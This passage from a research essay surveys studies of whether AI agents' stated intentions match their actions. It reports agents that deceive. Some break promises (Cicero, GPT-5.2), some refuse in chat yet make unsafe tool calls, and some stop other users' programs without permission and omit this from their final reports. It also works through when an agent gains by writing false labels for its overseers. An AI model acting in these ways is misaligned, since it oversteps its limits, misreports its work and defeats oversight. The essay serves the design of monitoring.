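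These results favor discrete labels for measurement. If Flash-Lite's real gap is 1.8%, roughly nine in ten of the mismatches the phrase search flags are false alarms. If an update doubled the real gap to 3.6%, an auditor using the tag could detect the change, but one using the phrase search would probably miss it among the reading errors. A tag doesn't need a reader, though a better reader than the phrase search, such as the three-model vote that Nguyen and colleagues used on driving text, would narrow the difference.

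The low gap is weaker evidence about the agents because the model writes the tag and the move in one output, seconds apart, and can copy the word it has just written. No card is dealt and no opponent bets in between, whereas a car that outputs "yield" may have to wait several seconds while the scene changes. Wang also didn't edit the tags to see whether the moves would change too, so the result shows that the tags predict the moves but not whether they cause them.

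DeepSeek-Reasoner produced no usable tag in 38% of its responses, sometimes because it ended its turn before writing the labeled answer. Wang excludes these responses from the 1.4% figure. An overseer who needs a label before every action would have to count them as failures, which gives a failure rate of about 39% (0.38 + 0.62 × 0.014).

### A decision that contradicts the agent's own numbers

Wang also tested whether decisions followed from the reasoning before them. In a separate run, agents had to write four lines before each move: their equity, the pot odds, a rule and a decision. Equity is roughly the chance of winning the hand. Pot odds compare the price of staying in with the money at stake:

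pot odds = cost of calling / (pot + cost of calling)

If the pot holds 50 chips and a call costs 10, the pot odds are 10/60 ≈ 0.167. A player with an equity of 0.42 would gain an average of 0.42 × 50 − 0.58 × 10 = 15.2 chips by calling, ignoring any later bets. The agents had to restate the rule, which was to fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it exceeds them by more than 0.05, and otherwise call.

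In one response, Haiku gave an equity of 0.42 and pot odds of 0.167. The threshold for raising was 0.217, so the rule required a raise. Haiku wrote "call" on its decision line, explaining that the hand's "marginal strength" didn't justify raising, and its move was a call. This response counts as consistent under the say-do gap because the label matches the move, even though the decision contradicts the three lines above it.

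Haiku produced 1,928 fully labeled decisions, and 731 of them differed from a reference move that Wang computed by simulating the rest of the hand. Wang could trace the cause of 653 of these differences. In 37.8% of the 653, Haiku's equity estimate was off by more than 0.15. Another 28.8% were close calls. In the remaining 33.4% (218 decisions), Haiku had plausible numbers and the correct rule but drew the wrong conclusion.

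In 99.5% of those 218 decisions, Haiku chose a more cautious move than its rule required. Wang argues that a model unable to compare two numbers would err in both directions. But raising is the boldest move, so when the rule requires a raise, Haiku can only err toward caution. Wang doesn't report how often the rule required a raise. If it nearly always did, the 99.5% would be weak evidence that Haiku could compare the numbers.

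A follow-up experiment gives better evidence that Haiku was hedging. Wang told some players to apply the rule mechanically, without second-guessing the quality of the hand. Misapplications of the rule fell from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions, and agreement with the reference move rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. Haiku could therefore apply the rule more often than it did. Of the remaining misapplications, 96.4% were still cautious.

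DeepSeek-Reasoner misapplied the rule in 3.1% of its fully labeled decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku. Most of DeepSeek-Reasoner's traceable errors came from poor equity estimates or close calls.

Haiku's caution may have been good poker, since the rule is crude and ignores how opponents will respond to a raise. But the one-word decision line predicted Haiku's next move much better than the reasoning that supposedly produced it. An auditor who read that line would have been wrong in 0.7% of decisions, compared with at least 11% for one who worked out the move from Haiku's stated numbers and rule.

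Giving players the rule in advance didn't reliably help. In the main games, a Haiku player with the rule in its instructions matched the reference 54.6% of the time, compared with 61.0% for one told only to think step by step. The test was partly unfair, because the instructions allowed the player to "call or raise" with good odds, but the reference often accepted only a raise.

### A refusal in another conversation

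Agreement drops when the statement and the action come from separate responses. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote matched versions of harmful requests in finance, healthcare, education and law. The model could only chat in one version and could call tools in another, for example to place a trade or change a student's grade. They then counted how many of the requests that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call.

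| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those with an unsafe tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral-7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command-R-7B | 67% | 10% |

Command-R had the lowest figure more because it rarely called a tool than because it was careful. It called one for only 11% of the harmful requests, and all of those calls were unsafe.

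Part of the difference may come from wording, because the tool versions named a specific tool to use and the chat versions didn't mention tools. The model also has no record of its chat refusal when it receives the tool request, so the refusal is not a statement of intent about the later call.

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, and found that models sometimes refused in text and made a forbidden tool call in the same interaction. This happened in 219 runs even though the instructions told the models to check that each action was authorized. In one run with a medical database, a model wrote that it had to follow data protection protocols, although it had queried and exported the protected data.

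Cartagena and Teixeira score only the final text, which the model writes after its tool calls. A refusal in that text is a false account of a call the model has already made, rather than a broken commitment. An overseer would read it too late to prevent the call.

### A judgment that an action is forbidden

A model can also judge an action correctly without deciding to avoid it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three open models the same scenarios in two forms. In one, the model had to answer "ALLOW" or "BLOCK" to a proposed tool call. In the other, it had to choose its next action from several candidate calls. In the 60 test scenarios, the proposed call would have worked but would have broken a stated policy, such as a rule about consent or approval.

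In 16 of the 60 scenarios, Qwen3-32B correctly labeled the forbidden call "BLOCK" but still gave it a higher score than the alternatives. Mistral Small did so in 35 scenarios and Gemma 3 27B in all 60. The scores measure how likely the model was to write each option, and no agent executed anything.

In this test, "BLOCK" is a judgment about what a policy allows, whereas a label such as "will not call" states what the agent intends to do. The difference is like that between knowing the speed limit and intending to keep to it. An overseer who wants to predict the agent's actions should therefore ask for its decision, and treat its opinion of what is allowed separately.

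Chen, Zhao and colleagues then tested whether the judgment affects the action. They altered the numbers inside each network in a direction that made "BLOCK" more likely. This shifted the judgment strongly but barely changed the preference for the forbidden call. The change in preference was only 1.0% to 3.6% as large as the change produced by an equally strong alteration in a direction derived from the actions themselves. They also placed both steps in one text, with "Safety judgment: BLOCK" before the request for an action. Strengthening the internal judgment just before the word "BLOCK" affected the later action no more than a random alteration did.

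Replacing the word "ALLOW" with "BLOCK" in the prompt had a much larger effect, shifting all three models away from the forbidden call.

| Model | Effect of writing "BLOCK" instead of "ALLOW" | Effect of the internal change, with "BLOCK" written |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small | 0.152 | 0.003 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.132 | 0.002 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.099 | 0.001 |

The numbers measure how far the forbidden call's score fell relative to the alternatives, on a logarithmic scale. A drop of 0.152 is modest and lowers the ratio between them by about 14%. The figures don't show how many choices this reversed.

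Another test on Mistral separated the effect of the label from that of the internal state behind it. The researchers took pairs of scenarios that differed only in whether the policy allowed the call, and swapped the model's internal state between them just before the judgment. They then passed on whichever label the model now favored. In the 10 of 120 swaps that flipped the label, the action preference moved by 0.135 toward the other scenario's. When the label stayed the same, the preference hardly moved. Ten cases is a small sample, but the result fits the others. It gives overseers some reason to have the agent write its label where the part that picks the action will read it.

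### Beliefs that predict decisions

Models sometimes give consistent answers to questions asked separately. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models about 500 cases in each of three domains: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment produced the higher result. Each model answered 16 questions per case in separate responses: three about how likely the event was, and 13 that called for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient.

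Smolin and Wilder then tested whether a single number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could account for all 16 answers. They estimated this number from one kind of answer and used it to predict the other kind. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In the best models, one stated probability had over 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

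This seems to conflict with the models that judged a call as forbidden and preferred it anyway. One likely reason is that the task in the tool studies pulled the model toward the forbidden call, while a screening decision has no user pressing for the wrong answer. Smolin and Wilder also tested newer and stronger models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, and the weaker models in their study were much less predictable.

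Their measure is also less strict, because a model can put cases in the right order and still act at the wrong threshold. For example, a model told to screen any patient whose risk is at least 20% might screen only those whose risk it puts above 40%. Its decisions would perfectly match the order of its stated probabilities, but it would leave a patient with a stated risk of 30% unscreened.

To detect such errors, Smolin and Wilder presented the same threshold in three ways. A bet that gains r points if the patient is ill and loses one point otherwise is worth taking when p × r > 1 − p, which gives

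p > 1 / (r + 1)

With r = 4, the threshold is 20%, so the model should take the bet in the same cases in which it would screen under a 20% rule, or under an instruction that missing an ill patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one. GPT-5.6 Terra acted close to the instructed thresholds in all three versions. Weaker models often required a higher probability when the decision was a bet. To predict an action from a stated belief, an observer therefore also needs to know the threshold the model actually uses, which a stated decision already reflects.

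Another experiment helps to explain why answers in separate responses differ. The researchers had two models reason about a case several times and asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers for one case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Reports and decisions also predicted each other better when both followed the same reasoning. A model that answers twice may reach a different belief each time, and a label from one response is then a weaker guide to an action in the other.

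### Walking into a wall after reporting it

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, studied an agent whose surroundings they knew exactly. The agent, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, moved through a 9 × 9 grid to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. It walked into a wall three times. When the researchers asked in a separate query whether that direction was blocked, it correctly answered yes each time.

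The three cases come from a set of 13 decisions that the researchers picked mostly for their failures, so they don't show how common this is. The query may also have led the model to check a wall that it had overlooked while choosing its move. The query therefore shows only that the model could find the wall, not that it had the wall in mind when it walked into it.

For a measure across all 3,194 decisions, Okcu and colleagues estimated the agent's beliefs about its position from its internal activity, and the value it placed on each position from its choices. The belief-action gap is the value the agent gives up by not taking the best move under its own beliefs:

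gap = expected value of the best move − expected value of the chosen move

Suppose the agent assigns an 80% probability to being in cell A and 20% to being in cell B. Moving up is worth 2 from A and 0 from B, and moving right is worth 1 from A and 3 from B. Moving up is then worth 1.6 on average and moving right 1.4, so an agent that moves right has a gap of 0.2.

The average gap was 0.467 when the agent had to move without reasoning and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The estimated beliefs about position became less precise after reasoning, so better knowledge of the grid doesn't explain the smaller gap. However, the estimated values predicted only 29% of new moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing among four moves. A large gap may therefore mean that the researchers misjudged what the agent was aiming for.

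### Choices that settle before the agent writes them down

Okcu and colleagues also followed 1,276 decisions as they formed, by cutting the reasoning off at many points and making the model choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, they could identify a sentence in which the model committed to its final move. The preference had settled before that sentence in all but one case, usually by several hundred tokens (a token is a word or part of a word).

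A decision tag at the end of such reasoning is somewhat like a fitted label, since it records a choice the network has already made. It is therefore unclear whether changing the written decision would still change the action.

Adding a sentence that stated a different decision often changed this agent's preferred move. The researchers' added sentence said that the model's second-choice move was correct. When the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, its preferred move switched every time. When that probability was 95% or more, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of all cases. However, the model had to choose immediately after the added sentence, and it might have returned to its original choice if it had had more time to reason.

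As in the study with "BLOCK" labels, changing the network's internal activity was far less effective than changing the written text. Pushing the activity in a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. Most driving models respond less to edits of their text than these agents do, perhaps because their cameras constantly provide competing evidence. A language-model agent can also bypass its label by using the rest of its prompt when it writes the action, but the label is text, like everything else it reads.

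### When another process holds the resource

The closest software equivalent to "yield" and "assert" arises when two programs need the same resource. *CLASHBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 268 such conflicts. In each, one program is already doing useful work and holds a resource, such as a network port, a file or the memory of a graphics processor. The user then asks an agent for something that needs it. The agent can stop the first program, but nobody has told it whether it may. The agent yields if it leaves the program alone and asserts if it takes the resource.

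Xie and colleagues tested 17 models in three coding tools: Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode. A language model read the record of each run and identified deliberate interference with the first program, with 98% accuracy on 50 runs that people checked. Under default instructions, agents interfered in 57.1% of runs. In 44.5% they completed the user's task while the first program failed.

In the default runs where the agent told the user about the conflict, the agent interfered before the user had decided in 65.6% of cases and stopped to let the user decide in 19.4%. The rest presumably include runs in which the agent found a way to do both tasks.

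These agents had no obligation to state a label, and Xie and colleagues didn't test one. Their figures still allow an estimate of what a required label toward the other program could have shown. Agents recognized the conflict in 64.7% of runs. They interfered in 68.5% of those runs and in 36.1% of the others. Out of 100 typical runs, that gives:

| | Interfered | Did not interfere |
|---|---|---|
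| Recognized the conflict | 44 | 20 |
| Did not recognize it | 13 | 23 |

In the 44 runs, an agent that labeled its intention accurately would have output "assert" before acting, and an overseer could have blocked the action. In the 13 runs, it would probably have output either no label toward the other program or one meaning "no conflict", so the overseer would have had no warning of the damage. This comparison assumes that having to write a label wouldn't change what agents notice or do, though it might well make them notice more conflicts.

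In one run, GPT-5.6-Sol had to start a training job and found that a running model server occupied 92% of the graphics processor. It wrote that it would stop the server, stopped it, and later reported the training as a success without mentioning the server. The label "assert toward the model server" would have been accurate and early enough to act on, and it would have recorded the conflict that the final report left out. Xie and colleagues found that 31.9% of the final reports they checked after a successful takeover mentioned neither the conflict nor the interference.

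GLM-5.3 had to create an audio file at a location where a recorder was still writing one. It called the existing file "stale" and replaced it. An intent label would hardly have helped, because the agent didn't treat the recorder as something its action could affect, just as a car can't label its intent toward a pedestrian it hasn't detected. Affected parties are easier to find in software, because an operating system can list the programs that hold a port or have a file open. A separate program could use that list to require a label toward each one. The list would miss a program that reads a settings file only occasionally. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 replaced a password-like key in such a file while another program depended on it.

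The list also needs more than two labels. In a conflict over processor time, one agent paused the other program's workers and resumed them later, describing this as less destructive than stopping them. In another conflict, the same model paused the workers when it ran in Claude Code but only lowered their priority when it ran in OpenCode. "Assert" would cover both a pause and a permanent shutdown, though an overseer might accept a pause and forbid a shutdown. A label such as "ask the user" would also be useful, because yielding silently leaves the user's task undone.

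Instructions alone didn't stop agents from interfering with other programs. When Xie and colleagues asked agents to avoid affecting existing programs, interference fell by about 7 percentage points, to 49.9%. Giving agents permission to stop programs raised it by about 8 points. Neither instruction much changed how often agents recognized the conflict. Cartagena and Teixeira found that models attempted forbidden tool calls at the same rate whether or not a program was blocking those calls. A required label would therefore protect the other program only if something outside the agent checked the label and withheld the command.

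The poker results don't show how well such labels would stay accurate over many commands, because a poker tag only has to stay accurate for one line of text. An agent that outputs "yield toward the model server" may run out of memory twenty commands later and reconsider, and none of these studies measured how often that happens. A checker could compare each command with the agent's current label. This is simple for a command that stops one process identified by number, but harder for the one that Qwen3.6-35B used in another run, which tried to stop every Python program on the machine without naming any of them.

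## When an agent gains by misstating its intention

Most of the mismatches described so far look like mistakes or weak links between label and action, but an agent can also give a false label because it gains by doing so. The game of Chicken is a simple example. Two drivers approach a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and each can yield or assert. Each cell of the table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

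| | Second driver yields | Second driver asserts |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver asserts | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose the first driver announces "I will assert" and the second believes it. The second driver loses 1 by yielding and 10 by asserting, and so yields. The first driver then gets 1 by asserting and 0 by yielding, and so does better by asserting as announced.

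Now suppose the first driver plans to yield. That driver gets 0 if the second driver expects "assert" and gives way, but −1 if the second driver expects "yield" and goes. So a driver who plans to yield also gains by announcing "I will assert".

The bluff works even on a sceptical second driver. If p is the probability that the first driver will assert, the second driver's expected payoff is −p from yielding and (1 − p) − 10p = 1 − 11p from asserting. Yielding is better whenever p is above 1/10, so the second driver should yield even if 85% of such announcements are bluffs.

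The same arithmetic shows why a driver might bluff. A driver does better by asserting than by yielding only if they are more than 90% sure that the other will yield. At 80%, asserting is worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 and yielding is worth −0.2, so the driver does best to announce "assert" and then yield. A false "I will yield" never helps the driver in this game, because it encourages the other to drive onto the bridge.

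### Which announcements deserve belief

Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send, aren't binding and can't be verified. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) give two tests for believing a message about the speaker's plans. A message is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In Chicken, "I will assert" is self-committing but not self-signaling.

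The economist Robert Aumann argued that a stated intention deserves no belief if the speaker would gain from stating it whatever they intended. In his example, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits. If only one hunts stag, that hunter gets 0 and the other gets 8. The message "I plan to hunt stag" is self-committing, since a hunter whose partner believes it gets 9 by hunting stag and only 8 by hunting rabbits. But a hunter who has already decided to hunt rabbits also wants the partner to hunt stag, because the rabbit hunter then gets 8 instead of 7. Farrell and Rabin take this argument seriously but suspect that talking would still do a good deal to help the two hunters coordinate on stag.

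Their optimism is harder to extend to Chicken, because the hunters prefer the same outcome while each driver wants to go first. If both drivers announce "I will assert", neither learns who will give way. Farrell and Rabin describe the same problem for a couple who want to spend the evening together but announce different destinations.

Labels can still be useful when there is a moderate conflict of interest, and a short list of them then has an advantage. Suppose cars display how urgent their trips are on a scale from 0 to 10, with all values equally common, and each car gains most if others believe its urgency is one point higher than it is. If cars can display any number, they will add a point, readers will learn to subtract one, and cars will then add two. Now suppose the only labels are "low", which covers 0 to 3, and "high", which covers 3 to 10. Readers will take "low" to mean 1.5 on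 average and "high" to mean 6.5. A car with an urgency of 2 does best if readers believe 3, and 1.5 is closer to 3 than 6.5 is, so the car displays "low" honestly. This illustrates a result, which Farrell and Rabin credit to Crawford and Sobel, that imprecise messages can stay credible because the only available exaggeration is larger than the sender wants.

### Who sees the label

An agent that displays its label to the van has a reason to bluff, because the van may brake in response. If only an overseer sees the label, that incentive disappears. But Farrell and Rabin point out that talk affects payoffs as soon as a listener responds to it. Overseers also respond to labels, so an agent may still gain by misstating its intention to them.

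Suppose an overseer blocks every "assert", and the agent expects the other driver to yield. If the agent honestly writes "assert", the overseer blocks it and its payoff is 0. If it writes "yield" and then goes first, its payoff is 1 before any penalty. Let d be the chance that the overseer detects the mismatch and F the penalty. The expected payoff of the false label is then 1 − dF, so the agent gains by lying whenever dF is less than 1. An overseer who checks one motion in twenty needs a penalty of 20. If a read-back rule checks every motion, a penalty just above 1 is enough. The overseer has an advantage over the van's driver, who can't penalize a bluff after giving way to it.

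Training rewards can also make labels misleading. If training gives a bonus for the label "yield" whatever the car then does, reinforcement learning will make that label more common without making the car more careful. A reward for consistency between label and plan counteracts this only if it exceeds what the agent gains from the mismatch. Penalties can distort labels the other way. If an agent is penalized heavily for writing "yield" and then going first, but not for writing "assert" and then yielding, it does best to write "assert" whenever it is unsure of its next move.

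Keeping the overseer's label private removes the incentive to bluff, but the incentive returns if a designer later shows that label on the outside of the car, where pedestrians may rely on it.

### Cicero's planned moves for itself and its partner

Cicero, which Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, is the fullest historical case of an agent that formed an explicit intention for each conversation partner. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, and then all submit their moves at the same time. A promise not to attack is a kind of "yield". Promises aren't binding, and a false one can help the player who makes it, because the player who believes it may leave a border undefended.

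*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) defines Cicero's intent as a set of planned moves for Cicero and for the partner it is writing to. A planning module predicts every player's moves from the board and the conversations so far, and chooses Cicero's own moves. For the partner, it selects the moves that would help Cicero most among those the partner is fairly likely to make. A language model then turns the two sets of moves into a message. For example, if Cicero plans to enter Bulgaria with the partner's help, the message may ask for that help. Cicero recomputes its intents every time it sends or receives a message, and at the end of the turn it plays its own moves from the latest one.

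The language model had to learn the link between intents and messages from human games, where nobody had recorded the players' intentions. The players' eventual moves were a poor substitute, since some players had lied and others had changed their plans. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to infer moves from conversations, using only turns in which a lie detector classified the player as truthful about their orders. For each message, they gave this model the conversation only up to that point, so later changes of plan couldn't affect the inferred intent. On a small test set, the inferred moves matched the content of the message 97% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler method.

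During play, Cicero based its messages on the moves it actually planned for the current turn. Experts examined messages from 126 situations and found 92.86% consistent with the plan, compared with 83.33% for a version without intents. One filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the plan, but it discarded 24% of all messages. Another filter dropped messages that would lower the expected value of Cicero's plan, such as one telling a victim about a coming attack. Cicero could therefore hide an attack by not mentioning it.

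These measures concern honesty at the moment of writing. Cicero had only a weak incentive to stick to what it had written earlier. When it chose its final move, it added 0.003 × log τ to the value of each option, where τ is the probability that a human player would make that move after the same conversation. A move with a probability of 1% loses only about 0.014 (0.003 × 4.6), which is small if values run from 0 to 1, as shares of the final score do.

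Cicero played 40 games in an online league and scored more than twice the average of its human opponents. Bakhtin and colleagues describe it as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners".

### The broken promises and the broader count

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined game records and reached a very different conclusion. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would defend it if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception and argue that it can't have been a change of mind, because Cicero promised to defend England after planning the betrayal with Germany.

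In other cases, Cicero made an agreement first and later turned against the other player. It agreed with England to keep an area free of troops and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that they attack England. Playing as Austria, it broke a non-aggression agreement with Russia and explained that it had expected Russia to betray it. When a player asked where it had been during a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. A record of planned moves couldn't have exposed that lie, because it wasn't about moves.

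Cicero's design suggests how it could make a false promise without planning to deceive. Its planner chose moves only for the current turn, and a model that imitated human players filled in the later ones. A promise to defend England in the future may therefore have come from the imitation model, because human players often make such promises, while the planner was preparing an attack. England was misled whether or not Cicero planned it, and Park and colleagues' charge of deception doesn't depend on such a plan. They define deception as a pattern of producing false beliefs in pursuit of some other outcome.

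Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, ran 24 games that mixed humans with copies of Cicero and measured how often players broke their promises. Their program extracted the moves each player had committed to in messages and compared them with the moves the player made.

| Sender and receiver | Messages | Broken commitments | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
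| Human to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| Human to human | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By this measure, Cicero broke its word less often than people did. The shares are low partly because they count all messages, many of which contain no commitment. Only 51% of the cases the program flagged were real, and it found only 71% of the real ones. If it misclassified informal human messages more often than Cicero's, some of the difference between Cicero and people would come from the program's errors.

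The players, however, thought Cicero lied more often than humans did. They marked 14.4% of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other humans. They knew that a bot was taking part, which may have made them suspicious. They were also poor at detecting lies, and correctly identified just five in the messages between humans.

The catalogue and the count are compatible because the program checks only specific moves in the current turn. It can't detect a broken alliance or a deception that builds up over a long conversation, which are the kinds of betrayal that Park and colleagues collected. Cicero may well have been more reliable than people about its next move and still have been an unreliable ally.

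### A lie and a changed plan

Wongkamjan and colleagues also count a change of plan as a broken commitment if the player doesn't communicate it. In their example, Germany agrees with England to move to Sweden but moves to Denmark instead, to defend against France. A timestamped log of Germany's plans and messages could show any of three histories.

| Minute | Lie | Silent change of plan | Announced change of plan |
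|---|---|---|---|
| 1: plan | Denmark | Sweden | Sweden |
| 2: message to England | "Sweden" | "Sweden" | "Sweden" |
| 6: plan | Denmark | Denmark | Denmark |
| 7: message to England | None | None | "Denmark after all" |
| 10: move | Denmark | Denmark | Denmark |

England sees the same thing in the first two cases. The overseer can tell them apart by Germany's plan at minute 1, which contradicts the message in the first case and matches it in the second. The silent change is still misleading from minute 6 on, because Germany could have corrected England's belief and didn't. In the left-turn example, the car that switched from "yield" to "assert" when the pedestrian waved changed its plan without lying.

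A record of an agent's plans can separate lies from changed plans only if the agent records each plan separately from its message, cannot edit the entry later, and acts on the recorded plan. Cicero meets the last condition because it plays its latest intent. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged Cicero's intents in their games, but used them only to measure whether players had persuaded one another.

Even a complete log can't settle every case. An agent could form an honest plan each time and drop it as soon as the other party has relied on it, and every entry would look like an innocent change of mind. An overseer would need to examine many changes together to check whether they follow new information, such as the pedestrian's wave, or occur whenever the other party can no longer respond.

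### What made breaking agreements unprofitable

Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, studied promises in Diplomacy played without natural language. Their agents agree on contracts that list the moves two players may make in the next turn. Any other move is a violation. When contracts were binding, agents that could make them won up to 2.49 times as often as agents that couldn't.

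The researchers then let some agents break their contracts. One kind, the Conditional Deviator, assumes that its partner will keep the contract and picks its own best move, even if the contract forbids it. These agents won two to three times as often as agents that always kept their contracts.

Two kinds of response reduced this advantage. Some agents refused to make any further contract with a player that had broken one. Others, called Sanctioning Agents, went further and tried to harm that player for the rest of the game. They chose the move with the highest value of

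own chance of winning − α × deviator's chance of winning

with α set to 1. Suppose one move gives the agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another gives them 17% and 15%. The scores are −0.10 and +0.02, so the agent gives up 3 percentage points of its own chance to take 15 from the deviator. When Sanctioning Agents were in the majority, Conditional Deviators won less often than they did.

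Deviating became unprofitable because every violation was visible, the penalty lasted for the rest of the game, and enough players still had the strength to impose it. Kramár and colleagues then tuned a deviator to exploit any exceptions. This Learned Deviator keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one rises above one threshold and the other players' ability to retaliate falls below another. With the best settings, it honored 99.7% to 99.8% of its contracts against six Sanctioning Agents. With one type of contract, it committed its first violation on turn 82 on average, in games that lasted about 101 turns. It won only 1.0% to 1.7% more often than its opponents.

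The 99.8% is less reassuring for an auditor than it looks, because the few breaches came when breaking a contract was worth most and when nobody could do much about it. An auditor who saw only a say-do gap of 0.2% would miss this pattern.

The penalties also harm the agents that impose them, so an agent that learns from experience might stop punishing deviators or start breaking contracts itself. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to stable. An outside overseer who can impose penalties without losing the game would avoid part of this problem.

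### Promises by general-purpose language models

General-purpose language models can now play Diplomacy without special training. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) used one language model to find promises in the messages of four models and another to judge whether the next moves kept those promises. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi K2 broke 51.2%. These are percentages of promises, so they aren't comparable with Cicero's 0.76%, which is a percentage of messages. Whether a promise was broken depended more on the type of promise than on the model that made it.

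| Promise | Share broken, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Stay neutral | 10.4–29.9% |
| Defend or not attack | 18.9–49.3% |
| Join an attack | 59.8–78.1% |
| Support another player's unit | 65.8–76.0% |

Duffy and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the models understand which promises would limit them most. At least part of it has a simpler explanation. A player can stay neutral by doing nothing, but supporting another unit requires a valid order, and these models often wrote invalid ones. A failure to act counted as a broken promise, so some of these "betrayals" were probably mistakes. The judges also agreed only moderately with one another (κ = 0.5).

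An agent can benefit from a reputation for breaking promises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), language models in simulated nuclear crises declared an intended action each turn before choosing the real one. In one crisis, GPT-5.2 built a reputation for "say-do gaps", then exploited it to strike when its opponents least expected it. An agent can therefore still exploit counterparties that have learned to discount its labels.

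Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six simple games and found that they departed from their public announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. However, the researchers assigned these announcements in the prompt, covering every possible announcement in turn, and asked each model for the action with the best outcome. Three of the games have two options and three have six, so a model that ignored its announcement would depart from it in 1/2 of the scenarios in the first group and 5/6 in the second, or 66.7% overall if all games count equally. GPT-5-mini's rate was exactly 66.7% at every group size. The result therefore shows that assigned announcements had little effect on what most of these models did, but not that the models break promises they choose to make. This may also explain why most of the models rarely mentioned in their reasoning that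 they were breaking a promise.

In a later study, *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let the models write their own announcements. Five agents played ten rounds of the same six games. In each round, each agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted, so the researchers could separate planned lies from later changes of plan.

In one game, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives 10 units of enjoyment and costs 8, while a cheap one gives 5 and costs 2. If all order the cheap dish, each gains 5 − 2 = 3, and if all order the expensive one, each gains 10 − 8 = 2. A single diner who orders the expensive dish gains 10 − 16/5 = 6.8 and leaves the others with 1.8 each. In groups of only GPT-5.2 agents, the agents broke their announcements 96.7% of the time and settled on the expensive dish. Llama 4 Maverick agents broke theirs 98.4% of the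 time, but in the opposite direction, announcing the expensive dish, ordering the cheap one and earning almost 3 each. An overseer who counted only mismatches between announcements and orders would have rated the two models as nearly identical.

Mixing models caused further problems. A lone Llama agent adjusted its orders to the other agents' announcements as if these were commitments. Playing with four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, it earned an average of 0.02 per round while they earned 2.62. When Claude and GPT-5.2 played together, both soon learned to announce "expensive" truthfully, and their trust in each other rose, but they kept ordering it and became no more cooperative.

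The private plans are the closest thing in these studies to a label that only an overseer sees. In the games where agents most often broke their announcements, more than 90% of the broken announcements already contradicted the agent's plan. An overseer with access to the plans could have predicted most of these lies before the other players acted on them. The exception was GPT-5.2 in a game where somebody has to volunteer to accept a lower payoff. It had planned only 4.5% of its broken announcements there, so an overseer reading the plans would have had almost no warning.

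The agents' actions may have matched their plans partly because the prompt repeated each agent's private plan just before its final choice. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the computation behind the action. The agents had no reason to disguise their plans, since they were told that other players wouldn't see them and nobody blocked or penalized an agent for what it wrote. If an overseer blocked every agent that planned to announce "cheap" and order "expensive", an agent could gain by writing a false plan. These experiments don't test whether agents would still write honest plans in that case.

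## What people and programs can do with a record of labels

Before an agent acts, a program can read its intent label and block the action. While the agent is acting, a mismatch between the label and the plan can trigger an alarm. After an incident, an investigator can use the stored labels to find out which part of the agent went wrong.

To support all three uses, a record needs six fields for each decision: the time, the counterparty, the label, the alternatives the decider considered, the label read back from the plan, and the label read back from the executed motion. At an assumed rate of two decisions a second, the earlier left turn includes twelve decisions toward the pedestrian, and the table shows three of them.

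| Time | Counterparty | Label | Alternatives | Plan read-back | Executed read-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | Pedestrian | Yield | Yield 90%, assert 10% | Yield | Assert |
| 1.0 s | Pedestrian | Yield | Yield 62%, assert 38% | Assert | Assert |
| 4.0 s | Pedestrian | Assert | Assert 88%, yield 12% | Assert | Assert |

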